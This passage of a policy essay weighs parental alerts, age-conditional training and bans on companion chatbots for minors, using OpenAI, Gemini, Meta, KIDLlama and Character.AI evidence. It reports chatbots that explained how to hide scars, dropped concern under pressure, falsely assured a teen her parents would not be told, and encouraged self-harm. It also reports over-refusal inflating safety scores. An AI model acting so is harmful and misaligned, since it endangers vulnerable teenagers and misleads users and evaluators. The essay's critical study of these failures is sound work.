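Automatic alerts to parents at this stage would include about seven false alarms for every true case. Human review can improve that ratio a lot. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the true cases and dismiss 95% of the false alarms.

| | Users at risk | Users not at risk | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | – |
| After the detector | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
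| After human review | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |

About seven in ten alerts sent to parents would now be correct. But the two stages together would miss 285 of the 1,500 users at risk, including 135 whom a reviewer wrongly cleared.

Reviewing 11,335 flags a week would also take about 945 hours at five minutes each, which is full-time work for 24 people. Reviewing flags for all of the roughly 100 million minors who reportedly use ChatGPT each week would take about 2,400 people. OpenAI described its reviewers as "a small team" when it launched the alerts, which suggests that few accounts have a linked parent or that its detector flags far fewer than 1% of users.

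False alarms also accumulate. 499 false alerts per million users each week would mean that about one family in 40 got at least one in a year, if each week's errors were independent. But the same teenagers would probably trigger them repeatedly, for instance because they write dark fiction or are studying *Romeo and Juliet*. Their parents might then ignore a real alert.

The 0.15% figure covers users of all ages, and the share among teenagers could be higher. If 1% of teenagers showed signs of suicidal intent, 48% of the same detector's flags would be correct before any human review. Operators therefore need to measure precision on teenagers' conversations, because the figure for the general population could be misleading. Even a correct flag in this example wouldn't establish that the user was in immediate danger.

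An operator can also raise precision by waiting for more evidence before sending an alert. A single ambiguous message may be a song lyric, but ten over a fortnight are more likely to reflect real distress. However, waiting delays the alert, which may then come too late if a teenager's first disclosure is her most urgent one.

### What triggers an alert to a parent

In their test of a simulated child's account, Ersoz and colleagues also checked the linked parent's inbox for alerts. Prompts about physical harm, pornography and health advice triggered alerts intermittently, with physical harm doing so most often. Prompts about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware triggered none. A question about making a large firecracker led to an alert within four minutes, but the parent received no alert when the child asked how to find out where someone lived, supposedly to plan a surprise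 party. ChatGPT also didn't alert the parent when it mistakenly refused homework questions.

The missing alerts don't show that OpenAI's detector failed, because OpenAI may have chosen not to tell parents about fraud or malware. At the time, it had promised alerts only for possible self-harm. That limit would be defensible, since every extra category would bring more false alarms and more intrusion. The researchers would rather let parents choose the categories and see brief summaries of what ChatGPT blocked.

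Their study also provides little evidence of how often alerts work. It doesn't give the number of sessions, so "intermittent" could mean that alerts worked in most sessions or very few. Nobody checked whether the synthetic prompts resembled real children's writing, and the team couldn't tell whether a missing alert was due to the detector, the reviewers or the email system.

OpenAI has since widened the alerts. In July 2026 it began notifying parents with linked accounts when it bans their teenager's account over violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). In August it added alerts about eating disorders.

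Common Sense Media then tested the alerts, and none of its test conversations produced one. It created more than a dozen free accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and had testers play four teenagers in crisis: two with eating disorders, one suicidal and one self-harming. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit about the crisis from the first few exchanges.

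Alerts did arrive on two other accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the teen launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one account, 541 of which called for a crisis resource. The parent got two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from the other account, and the parent again got two alerts, both within an hour of the relevant prompts. Neither of these later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and neither was repeated when the testers carried on.

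Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history rather than the severity of one conversation. That fits the reasoning about precision, since waiting for a pattern is one way to avoid false alarms. But four alerts are weak evidence. The accounts that produced alerts also seem to have been paid, while the new accounts were free, so history may not have been the only difference.

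OpenAI disputes the test. It checks a parent's identity before activating the link, which can take several hours, and a spokesperson said most of the tests may have ended before the controls were active. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), OpenAI said it had committed to sending alerts in under an hour once accounts are linked. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours. The verification delay may therefore explain many of the missing alerts, but not all of them. Repeating the test on accounts linked a week earlier would settle much of the dispute.

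An hour is still a long time in an emergency, though it would be an improvement on the 2025 launch, when MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that alerts would probably take hours. OpenAI reports that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, so a typical user would have closed the app well before her parent heard anything. Common Sense Media found that some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of the same kind of disclosure, so a faster response is possible, at least for services with far fewer users than ChatGPT.

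### When an alert could make things worse

One of the four simulated teenagers, Amara, was a suicidal 14-year-old living with an abusive father. She told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. No alert was sent, so the test can't show whether a reviewer would have seen that alerting her father could put her in more danger. OpenAI's help page lists no exception for cases where the parent is the threat. California's Adam's Law will require such an exception from July 2027.

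Alerts could also keep teenagers from asking for help. Mock and colleagues cite earlier research showing that adolescents often fear that if they tell a health provider about self-harm, the provider will call their parents. A teenager with the same fear about ChatGPT could say less, open an unlinked account or use another chatbot. The operator would then lose the chance to show her a helpline or alert anyone.

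OpenAI's main safeguards are that people review each self-harm concern before an alert goes out, parents never see the conversation, and a teenager has to agree to the link. It also tells parents to listen without judgment. Human review should reduce false alarms, and keeping the conversation private may save a teenager from explaining everything she wrote. Neither would help Amara much, since her father could react violently to the words "suicide or self-harm" alone. Her agreement to the link may not mean much if her father demanded it, and he would be notified if she ended it.

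OpenAI gives adults more control than teenagers over who is told about a crisis. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults choose this person. If ChatGPT detects a crisis, it warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Reviewers then decide whether to send the alert. Teenagers can link only to a parent or guardian. In one test, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old on a linked account that it wouldn't contact her parents, even though alerts were on.

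Developers could prevent that false reassurance fairly easily by putting the alert policy in the system prompt. An honest answer might stop some teenagers from talking, but the alternative is to mislead them into talking, and one unexpected alert could permanently destroy their trust. Letting teenagers choose a different adult to receive alerts is harder. An aunt or a school counsellor could be much safer than a parent, but a man grooming a girl online could persuade her to name him. OpenAI already cites the risk of linking a teenager to "a bad actor" as its reason for checking parents' identities.

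Adam's Law accepts a direct connection to a helpline instead of an alert to a parent. This seems the better default for a teenager who has said that her father is dangerous, because someone can help her without telling him. But it works only if the reviewer sees enough of the conversation to know about him. If the system passes on only the message that triggered the flag, the reviewer may see just that she is suicidal and that there is a phone number for a parent, and send the alert.

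## The case for training the model to treat minors differently

Suppose a fourteen-year-old asks a chatbot to suggest a series for the weekend. Her account shows that she is a teenager, but nothing in her message would trigger a crisis alert or a filter for violent content. Whether she gets a series made for adults depends largely on how the model uses her age. People who think the model must be trained to treat minors differently cite cases like this one to argue that, because the model writes every reply, its tendencies decide all the cases that the people writing the rules didn't foresee.

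*Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026) tested six models on 118 requests, each with a line stating that the user was a teen. Of these, 43 concerned subjects such as alcohol, e-cigarettes and sex, and the other 75 only asked for films or series. One of the six, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, judged whether each reply, including its own, was suitable for a teenager. Two of the other models also graded Qwen's film and series replies, and the three judges agreed 85% of the time. All six models did worse on the harmless-looking requests. Qwen gave no unsuitable replies on the risky subjects but gave them for 80% of the film and series requests, often recommending titles with adult ratings. The gap between the two rates was 54 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, 48 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15 for Gemini 3 Flash, whose gap could be due to chance.

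The team then changed one word in each film or series request, so that "popular TV series" became "explicit TV series". The rate of unsuitable replies fell in five of the six models, by as much as 57 points, mostly because the models refused. Gemini's rate rose sharply, perhaps because it took the word as a description of what the teenager wanted. Most of the models therefore seemed to react more to a suspicious word than to the user's age. Part of the change may be reasonable, since asking for something explicit is a worse request.

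Misra and colleagues also used activation patching, which copies a model's internal values from one sentence into its processing of another. In two open-weight models, copying the values for the suspicious word into the innocent request made unsuitable replies rarer, and the reverse made them more common. This worked only in the network's early layers, which previous research links to the processing of individual words. The researchers suggest that word association partly determines what the models treat as suitable for a child. The layer evidence is weaker than the evidence from the replies, because by the middle layers a network has often passed information about a word to other positions in the text.

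Other tests also suggest that information about the user's age isn't enough. *LUCid* (2026), the benchmark from which Misra and colleagues took their requests, reports that Gemini answered some questions about alcohol and refused others, although in both cases it had information showing that the user was underage. Apgard, which developed a benchmark on youth mental wellbeing, found that a prompt about the child improved every model's scores, but they stayed low on some kinds of conversation, such as those about concealing self-harm.

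A supporter of prompts could reply that the model needs a rule as well as the fact that "user is a teen". The operator could probably fix the problem with films by telling the model to respect age ratings, or by looking up each title's rating before showing the reply. But someone would then have to anticipate questions about video games, podcasts, gym routines and hitch-hiking, and nobody can list everything a teenager might ask about.

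Training has a similar problem, because developers train on examples that somebody thought of. If most of those examples come from familiar categories of harm, the model may learn those categories and little else, which could explain why Qwen refused sexual requests but recommended adult films. Training helps with unforeseen cases only if its effects carry over to subjects missing from the examples. A developer could test this by leaving one subject, such as gambling, out of the teen training and checking whether replies about gambling improve anyway.

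### Adult products with filters added

Critics often describe teen chatbots as adult products with filters added. Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) made this criticism of the under-13 and teen versions of Google's Gemini, and rated both "High Risk". Testers found that the filters gave some protection but let through unsuitable material about sex, drugs and alcohol, and that Gemini missed serious mental health symptoms. Gemini did tell children clearly that it was a computer and not a friend. Robbie Torney, who led Common Sense Media's AI programmes, said that AI for children should not be "just a modified version of a product built for adults".

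A year earlier, the same organisation had rated the teen version of Gemini "low risk" and noted its stricter content policies, according to Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024). The rating may have changed because the tests were harder, the product was different or expectations were higher.

*Google Gemini rated high risk for kids and teens* reports that Google disputed the 2025 assessment. The company told TechCrunch that it has safeguards for under-18s, tries to provoke bad replies in testing, and consults outside experts. It admitted that some of Gemini's replies had failed and said it had added safeguards in response. It suggested that Common Sense Media might have tested features that minors can't use, but it could not check because it had not seen the prompts.

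Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Gemini's school version found that administrators can mark a group of pupils as under 18, but that a five-year-old and a seventeen-year-old in such a group get the same replies, written at about a sixteen-year-old's level. In several cases, Gemini warned against something and then explained how to do it, such as by advising on how to hide scars after a warning about self-harm. When a tester described symptoms of psychosis, Gemini expressed concern but dropped the subject once the tester insisted that nothing was wrong. Google turned Gemini on by default for many school accounts in August 2026, according to Torney's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*.

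These faults don't all call for retraining. Gemini's school version does not use pupils' ages, and a prompt stating the age would probably fix much of the problem with difficult language. An output filter could catch advice on hiding scars if it were designed to look for it. The case for training is strongest for the model's backing down under pressure, which is harder to stop because the fault is in the model's behaviour and the reply contains no forbidden content. Apart from that fault, a product with an ordinary model and much better prompts, settings and filters could count as "built for children from the ground up".

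Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation help fund the Youth AI Safety Institute, which now does these assessments, so the institute has financial links to Google's competitors. Common Sense Media says the institute has complete editorial independence. The institute rated ChatGPT for Teens worse than Gemini, so bias in favour of its funders seems unlikely.

### How age-conditional training works

In age-conditional training, a developer teaches one model to answer the same message differently depending on an age signal in its input. In a simple version, the developer writes each question twice, once with a note that the user is under 18 and once with a note that the user is an adult, and pairs each version with a suitable reply. If the question asks for a diet plan, the adult might get general advice on losing weight gradually, while the teenager's reply would leave out targets and suggest talking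 to a doctor or parent.

Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the weights, *w*, to make the following sum over all the examples as small as possible:

−Σ log p_w(reply | age signal, conversation)

Here p_w is the probability the model assigns to the ideal reply, so reducing the sum makes ideal replies more likely. The conversation is identical in each pair, so the model can fit both replies well only by using the age signal.

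The developer also needs pairs in which the two replies are the same. Without them, the model could learn to be cautious with under-18s about everything, even harmless topics such as algebra. The developer can then use reinforcement learning, with a grader that applies the teen rules when the signal indicates a minor and the adult rules otherwise.

Age-conditional training uses both layers, because the system layer still has to supply the age signal in a form the model recognises. A company that uses it therefore still has to check ages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a different purpose. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dangerous requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

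Training can also make prompts more effective. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes fine-tuning small open-weight models to follow system prompts more reliably. On a test of obeying rules in the prompt, one model scored 83.2 after supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. It scored only 58.0 after preference training alone.

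That sort of training would help a model follow a teen prompt, even though it has nothing to do with age. In OpenAI's tests, Astra followed higher-ranking instructions 99.99% of the time when users tried to override them, although OpenAI had also trained it against similar automated attacks. The more reliably models follow instructions, the less a developer needs age-specific training for anything a prompt can spell out. Age-specific training would still matter for cases the prompt doesn't mention, such as the series recommendation.

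### OpenAI's teen training and test scores

OpenAI uses both training and measures outside the model. Some aims in its Under-18 Principles are difficult to turn into a filter, such as treating teenagers "like teens", without condescending to them or treating them as adults. OpenAI trained the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 with additional teen safety data, meant to stop the model from engaging in romantic roleplay with teenagers, encouraging age-restricted challenges or presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. For Astra, the company added new teen safety training to post-training, which it says allows more consistent protection when a user is known or predicted to be under 18.

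With the August update, OpenAI published its first separate test results for under-18s. The table compares the model that ChatGPT had used since June with its replacement. A score of 1 means every reply met OpenAI's standards for teenagers.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 36.5% to 19.2% |
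| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 27.5% to 13.5% |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 16.8% to 12.8% |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 3.8% to 2.9% |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 2.3% to 1.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 6.3% to 7.9% |

The failure rate fell by about half in the two weakest categories. It rose slightly for emotional reliance, even though the extra training was partly meant to discourage teenagers from using the model in place of real relationships.

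According to OpenAI, none of the differences was statistically significant. That is surprising for eating disorders, where a rise from 0.635 to 0.808 would be significant on an ordinary test of two independent samples with more than about 50 cases per model. OpenAI may have tested only a few dozen cases in that category or used a stricter test.

Parents also can't use the results to work out how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. OpenAI chose some of the hardest examples from real use, including adversarial ones, so a 19% failure rate on eating disorders doesn't mean that one in five ordinary questions about food gets a bad reply.

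The scores also don't show how much the teen training helped, because GPT-5.6 Sol differs from its predecessor in many ways. It scored 15.6 points higher on a test of answering health professionals' questions, and a better understanding of health may explain some of the improvement on eating disorders. To isolate the training's effect, OpenAI would need to test the same model with and without the teen training, each time with and without a teen prompt. It has published no such comparison. If the prompt alone produced most of the gain, a business that rents its model could get nearly the same protection without retraining.

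Later models improved further. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains again in eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, also improved on its predecessor in all six, and the still cheaper GPT-6 Luna improved in five. This consistency makes chance a less likely explanation. But OpenAI tested Astra "with U18 protections in place", so its results may reflect instructions or other safeguards as well as training.

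A model can also do well on a safety test by refusing too much. OpenAI warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores for resisting manipulation may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, even when requests are legitimate. A model that refused to tell a young swimmer how much to eat on training days would be unlikely to lose points on eating-disorder questions. A fair test of training a model for teen users would also include harmless questions and count the helpful replies.

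Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens were less encouraging, since several protections still failed after the August launch. OpenAI had released its newly trained model less than two weeks before the launch, so the testers probably tested a product with both teen training and teen settings. Their results don't show which layer was at fault, but they suggest that having both doesn't guarantee good replies.

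### Meta's training on teen topics

Meta also says it trains its models to treat teenagers differently. In November 2025, Common Sense Media found that Meta AI and other chatbots missed signs of mental illness. A Meta spokesperson responded that the testing took place before important safety updates. According to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*, the spokesperson added that Meta trains its AIs to avoid unsuitable conversations with teenagers about suicide, eating disorders and self-harm, and to point them to expert help.

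The statement doesn't show how well this training works. If Meta is right about the timing, Common Sense Media's test can't show it either.

Earlier that year, Reuters had reported that Meta's internal documents allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" interactions with young users. A model successfully trained to follow that standard would still have behaved badly. Retraining therefore depends on the company's written rules just as much as prompts and guard models do, and takes longer to correct when those rules are wrong.

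### Models fine-tuned for children

A developer can also make a separate model for children instead of teaching one model to distinguish them from adults. Arif and colleagues tested existing models and also built one for children aged 7 to 11, called KIDLlama, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model.

The team asked six stronger models to answer children's questions. A seventh model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, criticised the answers and the six revised them, in two rounds. The team kept only the answers that DeepSeek gave full marks on every measure, which left 22,097 training examples. They used these for supervised fine-tuning of KIDLlama, then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a smaller guard model scored its answers and suggested improvements.

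The fine-tuning improved answers to children's questions that suggest a parent is causing harm, which a general age instruction might not do. In these cases, "talk to your parents" is dangerous advice. Among 65 replies that existing models gave to such questions without being told the user's age, about a quarter recommended a parent or relative without qualification. In a narrower comparison of 16 replies, KIDLlama always named another safe person, such as a teacher or school nurse, while the original Llama model never did so explicitly. An operator could write a prompt telling the model to name another safe person, but would first have to notice the problem.

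Three annotators also preferred KIDLlama's answers to those of a much larger model, Qwen-3.6-27B, which had scored 4.98 out of 5 in the team's earlier test when told the child's age. Across 270 judgements, they chose KIDLlama 60% of the time and Qwen 36%, and called the rest ties. A child psychologist and a second reviewer with training in psychology also preferred KIDLlama, finding it clearer and more empathetic, though they also suggested reducing excessive validation. These human judgements matter because DeepSeek had both selected the training examples and scored the finished model, so KIDLlama may partly have learned to match DeepSeek's scoring criteria.

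The human comparison shows that fine-tuning can produce a small model that people like for children. It doesn't show that fine-tuning works better than prompting, because KIDLlama and Qwen differ in much more than their training for children. The stronger models that wrote the team's examples could already produce excellent answers after two rounds of criticism, so an operator could get similar answers by running the same process before each reply, without changing the chatbot's weights. That would be slow and expensive at ChatGPT's scale. The main benefit of fine-tuning here may be that a cheaper model can match that quality in one quick reply.

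### Costs and side effects

KIDLlama suggests that computing power need not be a major obstacle to fine-tuning. Its developers used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Writing good examples and testing the result probably cost more than the computing, and a developer may have to repeat much of this work for each new model. A small company that downloads an open-weight model could afford the training but might struggle to hire child psychologists to check the results.

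The risk to adults is that teen training could also change how the model treats them. OpenAI has seen training spread this way before, when it rewarded goblin metaphors in one personality and they appeared far beyond it. Teen training that spread might lead the model to recommend only family films to an adult, or make it too cautious about a novelist's violent scene. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models, which suggests that its teen training did not make it more cautious overall, but that result could hide a small effect on particular subjects. To check, OpenAI could put its teen test questions to Astra with an adult signal and compare the answers with those from a version without the teen training.

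An adapter offers a way around this problem, because the operator could use it only for teenagers' accounts and leave adults with the original model. But the operator would then have two models to test and maintain, and an adult whom the age check mistakes for a teenager would get the teenagers' version.

Correcting a model through training takes longer than editing a prompt, but it can take less than a year. OpenAI's under-18 score for sexual content rose from 0.888 for the original GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.958 after the May update. If new training produced that gain, OpenAI made a large correction between two versions of the same model. The score for eating disorders stayed between 0.635 and 0.657 through the May and June updates, so some weaknesses last longer. Facts that change, such as helpline numbers, are better kept outside the model's weights.

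### When the model doesn't know the user's age

Teen training does little for teenagers whom the product treats as adults. If *m* is the share of minors it misses, *t* the share of suitable replies when the model receives the teen signal, and *a* the share when it doesn't, then

share of suitable replies to minors = (1 − m)t + ma.

Suppose the product misses 12% of minors, the figure reported for ChatGPT, and *a* is 60% on a set of hard questions. If training raises *t* from 80% to 90%, the share of suitable replies to all minors rises from 77.6% to 86.4%. Most minors benefit, but the missed 12% get the same replies as before.

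This weakness is a reason to train the model to behave well with everyone wherever adults would lose little. It isn't a reason to prefer teen prompts and teen filters to training, because they share it. OpenAI already applies some protections to everyone. It bans romantic roleplay only for teenagers, but its standard for Astra is that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. A fifteen-year-old who has claimed to be 25 would benefit from that rule even if the age check never caught her.

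## The case for keeping minors off companion chatbots

A companion chatbot could harm a fifteen-year-old without sending a reply that a filter should block. Suppose she spends every evening talking to a character that remembers her day and always takes her side. Each message may be kind and suitable for her age, but after a few months she may have stopped calling her friends. People who want to keep minors off companion chatbots worry about this relationship as much as about explicit or dangerous replies. They argue that nobody has shown filters or training can make it safe, and that companies shouldn't offer it to children until somebody does.

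Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use social AI companions, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education website. Common Sense Media also assessed Character.AI, where people chat with AI characters mostly made by other users, and warned that attachments to the characters could interfere with human relationships. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who founded a children's digital rights charity, argues that chatbots, like toys, cars and medicines, should have to meet safety rules before they reach users.

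In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have banned companion chatbots for children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he thought it might unintentionally lead to a total ban. He was probably right about its effect. A language model can write almost anything if a user pushes hard enough, so few operators could show that a sexual reply was unforeseeable, however good their filters. Supporters could answer that a company that can't rule out such replies shouldn't offer the product to children. In 2026 Newsom signed Adam's Law, which covers much of the same conduct but requires only reasonable measures.

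### Services, characters and features

An operator can exclude minors from its whole service, from companion characters or from a single feature, and minors lose much more from some of these exclusions than from others.

Anthropic excludes minors from its whole consumer service, so a seventeen-year-old isn't allowed to use the Claude app even for calculus homework. Anthropic said in December 2025 that a classifier flags conversations in which a user claims to be under 18, and that it disables the account if a review confirms it. ChatGPT had no such rule when Common Sense Media's testers told it they were 13. A teenager who never mentioned her age could still keep her Claude account, but Anthropic was developing another classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor.

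Meta's approach is narrower. In October 2025 it announced controls that would let parents cut off a child's access to AI characters in its apps, including Facebook and Instagram, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025). Parents would also be able to block individual characters and see summaries of the topics their teenagers discuss. These controls leave Meta's general assistant available, and they keep a teenager away from the characters only if a parent uses them.

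Since 25 November 2025, Character.AI has barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, but it kept other features for them, such as making videos and stories. New York's S9051B also restricts individual features, although the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026) described an earlier version as a chatbot ban.

Removing the companion feature fits the argument best, because it ends the relationship and leaves the rest of the product available. But a general assistant may have no companion feature to remove, since the same model answers a teenager's chemistry question and responds to her account of a lonely weekend. If a law banned companion chatbots for minors and defined them as broadly as SB 243 does, she could lose the chemistry help too.

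### What Character.AI tried before it excluded minors

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that extensive and deeply intimate conversations with the service's chatbots caused his death (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Two Texas families also sued, on behalf of children aged 11 and 17. They alleged that a chatbot told one child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time.

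Character.AI tried other safeguards before it excluded minors. The Deccan Herald reported that by October 2025 the company was sending minors to a version that ran on a different model and restricted the available characters and conversations. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* also described a link to a suicide helpline when a conversation touched on self-harm, and a reminder after an hour of chatting.

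On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s anyway. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it cited questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", and the change affected about 10% of its 20 million users. The decision is stronger evidence for excluding minors than a campaigner's argument because the company was giving up about two million users.

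Still, the decision doesn't establish that the safeguards had failed. Character.AI had relied on users to enter their own birth dates, so an unknown number of children were using the adult version, where the teen safeguards didn't apply. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that a suit by Kentucky's attorney general describes conversations from 2025, some allegedly with children, in which chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. Unless those children were using the teen version, their conversations are better evidence about the age check than about the teen safeguards. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026, after the company had added further protections.

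Lawsuits and questions from regulators also gave Character.AI reasons to act. Futurism's *Scratch That* pointed out that the announcement cited no internal safety research. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company had measured harm in its teen version or had decided the legal risk was too high.

A trial might have shown whether the chatbots caused the harm and whether better safeguards would have prevented it. But in January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

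Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's court filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without its legal costs, so the loss of its teenage users may not explain the bankruptcy. The winning bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, will not receive any accounts or data belonging to under-18s, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). If the court approves the sale after hearings on 7 and 8 December, the minors who still use the service for stories and videos seem likely to lose their accounts. The accounts of minors whom Character.AI has mistaken for adults would presumably transfer to the new owner.

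### A federal ban

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban all companies from offering AI companions to minors, according to KnowTechie. Congress had not enacted it by the end of November 2026. On 30 November, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) noted that no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants Congress to impose a duty of care that would require companies to prevent foreseeable harms to minors and publish safety test results.

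Several other bipartisan Senate bills would let minors keep using chatbots under stricter rules. Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz's CHATBOT Act would let parents set time limits and turn off push notifications. John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act in June 2026 to deal with children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A July bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and ban romantic interactions between chatbots and children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

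The House and Senate also disagree about how strict to be. The House passed a package of online child-safety measures in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals, some about chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

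### What teenagers would lose

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes banning chatbots for all minors. Ambrose (2026) makes its case in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose accepts that recent child suicides show a need for regulation, but argues that legislators are copying bans and age checks from social media policy. Ambrose says these measures cut children off from a technology's benefits without targeting its risks, and inconvenience adults too. ITIF prefers parental controls, specific rules for conversations about suicide, and more research.

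When he vetoed AB 1064, Newsom also argued that teenagers should be able to use chatbots so they can learn how AI works, how to use it safely and how to judge its answers. This is a good argument against barring them from general assistants, but a much weaker one for letting them use companion chatbots, since a fifteen-year-old can learn to check a chatbot's claims while using a general assistant for history homework.

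The benefits of companion chatbots are harder to judge. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis suggests that companions, at their best, could improve social skills and ease loneliness. Common Sense Media acknowledges at least two studies that point to a benefit for lonely users, but considers the evidence shaky. Teenagers with few friends might benefit most from a companion, but they might also be the most likely to depend on it.

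Exclusion can also hurt teenagers who are already attached to a chatbot. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, called the company's ban a "good first step" but criticised it for not addressing how suddenly losing access might affect them. Character.AI phased in the ban over less than a month, starting with a two-hour daily limit for under-18s that it planned to lower in stages. One teenager wrote "I cried over it for days", according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*. KnowTechie reported that another user was angry but glad that an addiction might finally end. Both sides could cite these posts, since the grief is a harm caused by the ban and also a sign of the dependence that worried its supporters.

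ITIF's alternative to checking everyone's age is a "child flag", which resembles California's device age signal but is optional. If a parent turned it on, apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to block the child from that content. Adults would not have to prove their age, but a child whose parent never turned on the flag would be treated as an adult. A legislature could also use the flag to enforce a ban on companion chatbots by classing them as age-restricted, so ITIF's objection to universal age checks does not apply to every ban.

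### Where the excluded teenagers went

After Character.AI announced its ban, teenagers filled Reddit threads with requests for alternatives, and small developers went looking for these teenagers. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed dozens of companion and roleplay services and interviewed four developers. One of them, Dennis Colley, launched a service called HereHaven in January 2026 and described its core users as "16 to 25, give or take". He said he was "totally trying to capitalise on" people leaving Character.AI.

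Many of these services had weaker protections than the one the teenagers had left. Some asked for no proof of age beyond a ticked box. One popular character was looking for a "perfect suicide partner". OpenCharacter, which drew its early users from Character.AI communities, let people connect models stripped of their safety training. Seewa AI promised users that their conversations were private, but its only developer could read all of them. Another developer thought stronger age checks would just drive users away.

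The investigation shows that teenagers could easily find a less careful service, but not how many did. Character.AI's ban affected about two million minors. OpenCharacter reported 100,000 users and Seewa AI fewer than 400, but neither figure separates minors from adults, and OpenCharacter didn't collect ages. Some of the two million may have moved to a large uncensored service or to ChatGPT. Others may have lied about their age to stay, or stopped using companions.

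A law keeping minors off companion chatbots would leave them fewer alternatives than a decision by Character.AI alone, because it would also cover HereHaven. But it would be hard to enforce against a service that one person built in three weeks. Cristina López G, who co-wrote a report on harmful chatbots, told the Bureau that some users already teach each other to build chatbots without any safeguards. They can do this without a chatbot company by using an open-weight model.

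### When a ban protects more than a teen version

Operators can exclude minors without changing the model, by refusing the account or turning off the feature. But exclusion works only as well as the age check. Minors it misses get the adult version, and they have more reason to lie about their age if telling the truth means losing the companion altogether.

In the earlier example of teen training, the age check missed 12% of minors, who then got the adult version. On a set of hard questions, 90% of the teen version's replies were suitable, compared with 60% of the adult version's, so 13.6 of every 100 replies to minors were unsuitable. If the operator excludes minors instead, only the missed 12% keep chatting, and the number of unsuitable replies falls to 4.8 for every 100 that minors would have received without the exclusion.

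Now suppose that a share *d* of the excluded minors' conversations moves to a service where half the replies are unsuitable. The number of unsuitable replies becomes

4.8 + (88 × *d* × 0.5) = 4.8 + 44*d*.

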